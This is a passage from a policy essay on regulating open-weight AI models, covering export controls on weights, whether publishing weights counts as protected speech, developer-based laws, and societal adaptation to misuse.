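Before a model's weights are published, one company holds them, and officials know where to find that company. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights better than anything else connected with a hosted model, because they are the technology itself. But the United States has no standing licence requirement specifically for weights. The November rule removed the only entry for model weights from the export control list when it formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. Mayer Brown points out that the department could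 add a new entry through a category reserved for emerging technologies. It could also send a company another "is informed" letter.

Once a model is published, officials can no longer control it by licensing a single holder. They can still restrict the chips needed to run the largest models for many users, and they can punish a company that knowingly supplies a weapons programme. Neither measure would affect a poisoner who rents a machine for an hour.

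An American licence requirement would also not cover the companies that matter most. China's government could restrict Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks some observers were wrong to take the remark about open source as a promise that releases would continue.

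Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, recommends competing with Chinese companies by making safer American open-weight models a national priority. Such models could set better defaults for the businesses that adopt them. They would do little against deliberate misuse unless their developers also filtered the training data, and even then people could choose a Chinese model.

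### Whether publishing weights is speech

Requiring a licence to publish looks like a prior restraint, the kind of rule Bernstein challenged when he wanted to publish his encryption program. His case shows that a court could strike down such a rule, but it is not binding because the appeals ruling in his favour is no longer in force. In *Junger v. Daley*, a similar case from 2000, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

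Neither case dealt with anything like model weights. Judges could treat source code as a language because programmers read it and learn from it, but nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn what the developer meant. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) relies on this difference, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine.

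Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects language models. One article in Lawfare contends that the models are models of expression and have a clear claim to be "pure speech", so courts should apply their strictest test to any regulation of them. Another, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, replies that a chatbot's answers are not well understood as messages from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT can name a favourite Beatle without the user or anyone at OpenAI agreeing with the choice. The second article accepts, however, that some laws on model weights could still violate the First Amendment.

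Rozenshtein's distinction seems the stronger one for a file of weights on its own. It is weaker when a researcher publishes the weights with code and a paper so that others can check an experiment, because the weights are then part of an explanation.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections without waiting for the courts to decide. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, is a well-known American model for such protections. Under it, officials must decide within a short fixed time and carry the burden of proof, and a court must be able to rule promptly. The judges who sided with Bernstein found similar protections missing from the encryption rules.

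Protections of this kind would place little burden on a regulator. A developer preparing to publish a large model could wait a few weeks for a decision, and officials who had tested the model would have evidence to show a judge. The June letter to Anthropic would not have met the standard. It took effect at once, it included no test that Anthropic could pass, and according to the company it gave no detailed explanation of the danger. Its main advantage was speed. To act as quickly under a licensing law, officials would need a separate emergency power, perhaps one that expired after a few days unless a court extended it.

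### Regulating the company instead of the model

The California and New York laws apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and they already reserve most duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. A purely developer-based law would drop the compute test and apply to any company that spent or earned enough on AI, whatever the size of its individual models.

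A law that regulated large AI developers instead of individual models would solve several problems with compute thresholds. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI might make a small model with dangerous hacking ability by distilling a larger one. Under a compute threshold, lawyers would have to work out which operations count. A developer-based law would cover the company without that calculation, and would still cover it if better training methods reduced the compute it needed. Officials could also set company-wide rules on protecting weights from theft, employees' ability to report problems, and the internal use of unreleased models. Small businesses would know that they were exempt.

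The approach relies on frontier development staying expensive, which was still true in late 2026. It also suits the way governments and developers have begun to work together. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing for joint testing. These commitments cover all its future models. They are voluntary, and Anthropic announced them on the day the government lifted its controls.

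Mandatory versions could face a constitutional challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, which can protect a company from being forced to speak. They describe California as an early test case. Requiring companies to let inspectors examine a model in private would probably raise fewer constitutional problems than requiring them to publish a report about it.

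Rules that cover only companies with large budgets or revenues miss everyone else, including someone who retrains an open-weight model for $400. Lowering the spending threshold enough to include that person would also bring in every school and shop that adapts a model. A revenue threshold can also miss a company that gives away a strong model and earns little, although a spending threshold would usually catch it.

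Lawmakers can narrow the gap by making a large developer responsible for what others could foreseeably do with its weights. The developer would have to test a version with the refusals removed before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did voluntarily with gpt-oss. California's vetoed SB 1047 took this approach to derivative models. This approach puts the duty on a developer that can afford the test and can still decide not to publish. It doesn't help when the developer is in another country, or when small changes by different people add up to a model that no one tested.

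### Preparing for an ability to spread

Every control so far delays the spread of an ability without ending it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that governments should therefore also reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread. They call this *adaptation* and present it as a supplement to other controls. They point out that limiting who can develop or obtain a model becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

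"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it and remedy its effects. Suppose someone plans to release toxic gas in a station. Shops could make the attack less likely by refusing to sell large quantities of two ingredients together. Gas detectors and good ventilation would keep an attack from hurting many people. Hospitals with an antidote and trained staff would save some of those who were hurt. None of these measures depends on whether the attacker got instructions from a hosted model, a retrained copy or a book.

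Helen Toner of CSET explains in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the first model with a new ability is expensive and only a few companies can build it, but the cost then drops until almost anyone can have the same ability. She calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer* and wants governments to use it to prepare. Trying to prevent the spread permanently would require officials to monitor ever smaller amounts of computing, and eventually ordinary people's computers.

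Her argument gives the other controls a more modest goal that they are more likely to achieve. A rule on rented chips is useful if the time it adds to the buffer outweighs the rule's drawbacks, even if China eventually matches a frontier model. Whether anyone uses the extra time is a separate question, because no export rule pays for a hospital's software updates or a station's gas detectors.

The usual reply is that some harms happen too fast for any defence. An attacker can choose when to act and needs only one weak point, while defenders may have to protect every building or person. The standard example is a new infectious disease, because it spreads by itself after a single release. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, even with enormous public spending, and much of the world waited longer for doses. Eleven months is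 longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking in 2026, and nobody can start developing a specific vaccine until they know what the disease is.

Supporters of adaptation can answer that many defences, such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks, early detection of outbreaks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would work against many diseases. Governments can start on these before any model has the dangerous ability. How much they help depends more on biology and public budgets than on AI. A buffer of a few months can give governments enough time to finish preparing where general defences are strong, but it only postpones the harm where they are weak.

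For an ability of that last kind, a delay would have to last until the defences existed, which could take many years. Every company able to train such a model would have to keep its weights private and secure until then. An American licensing law could require this of American companies, but the delay would also need the agreement of the Chinese government, which has not yet decided what it wants its own developers to publish.
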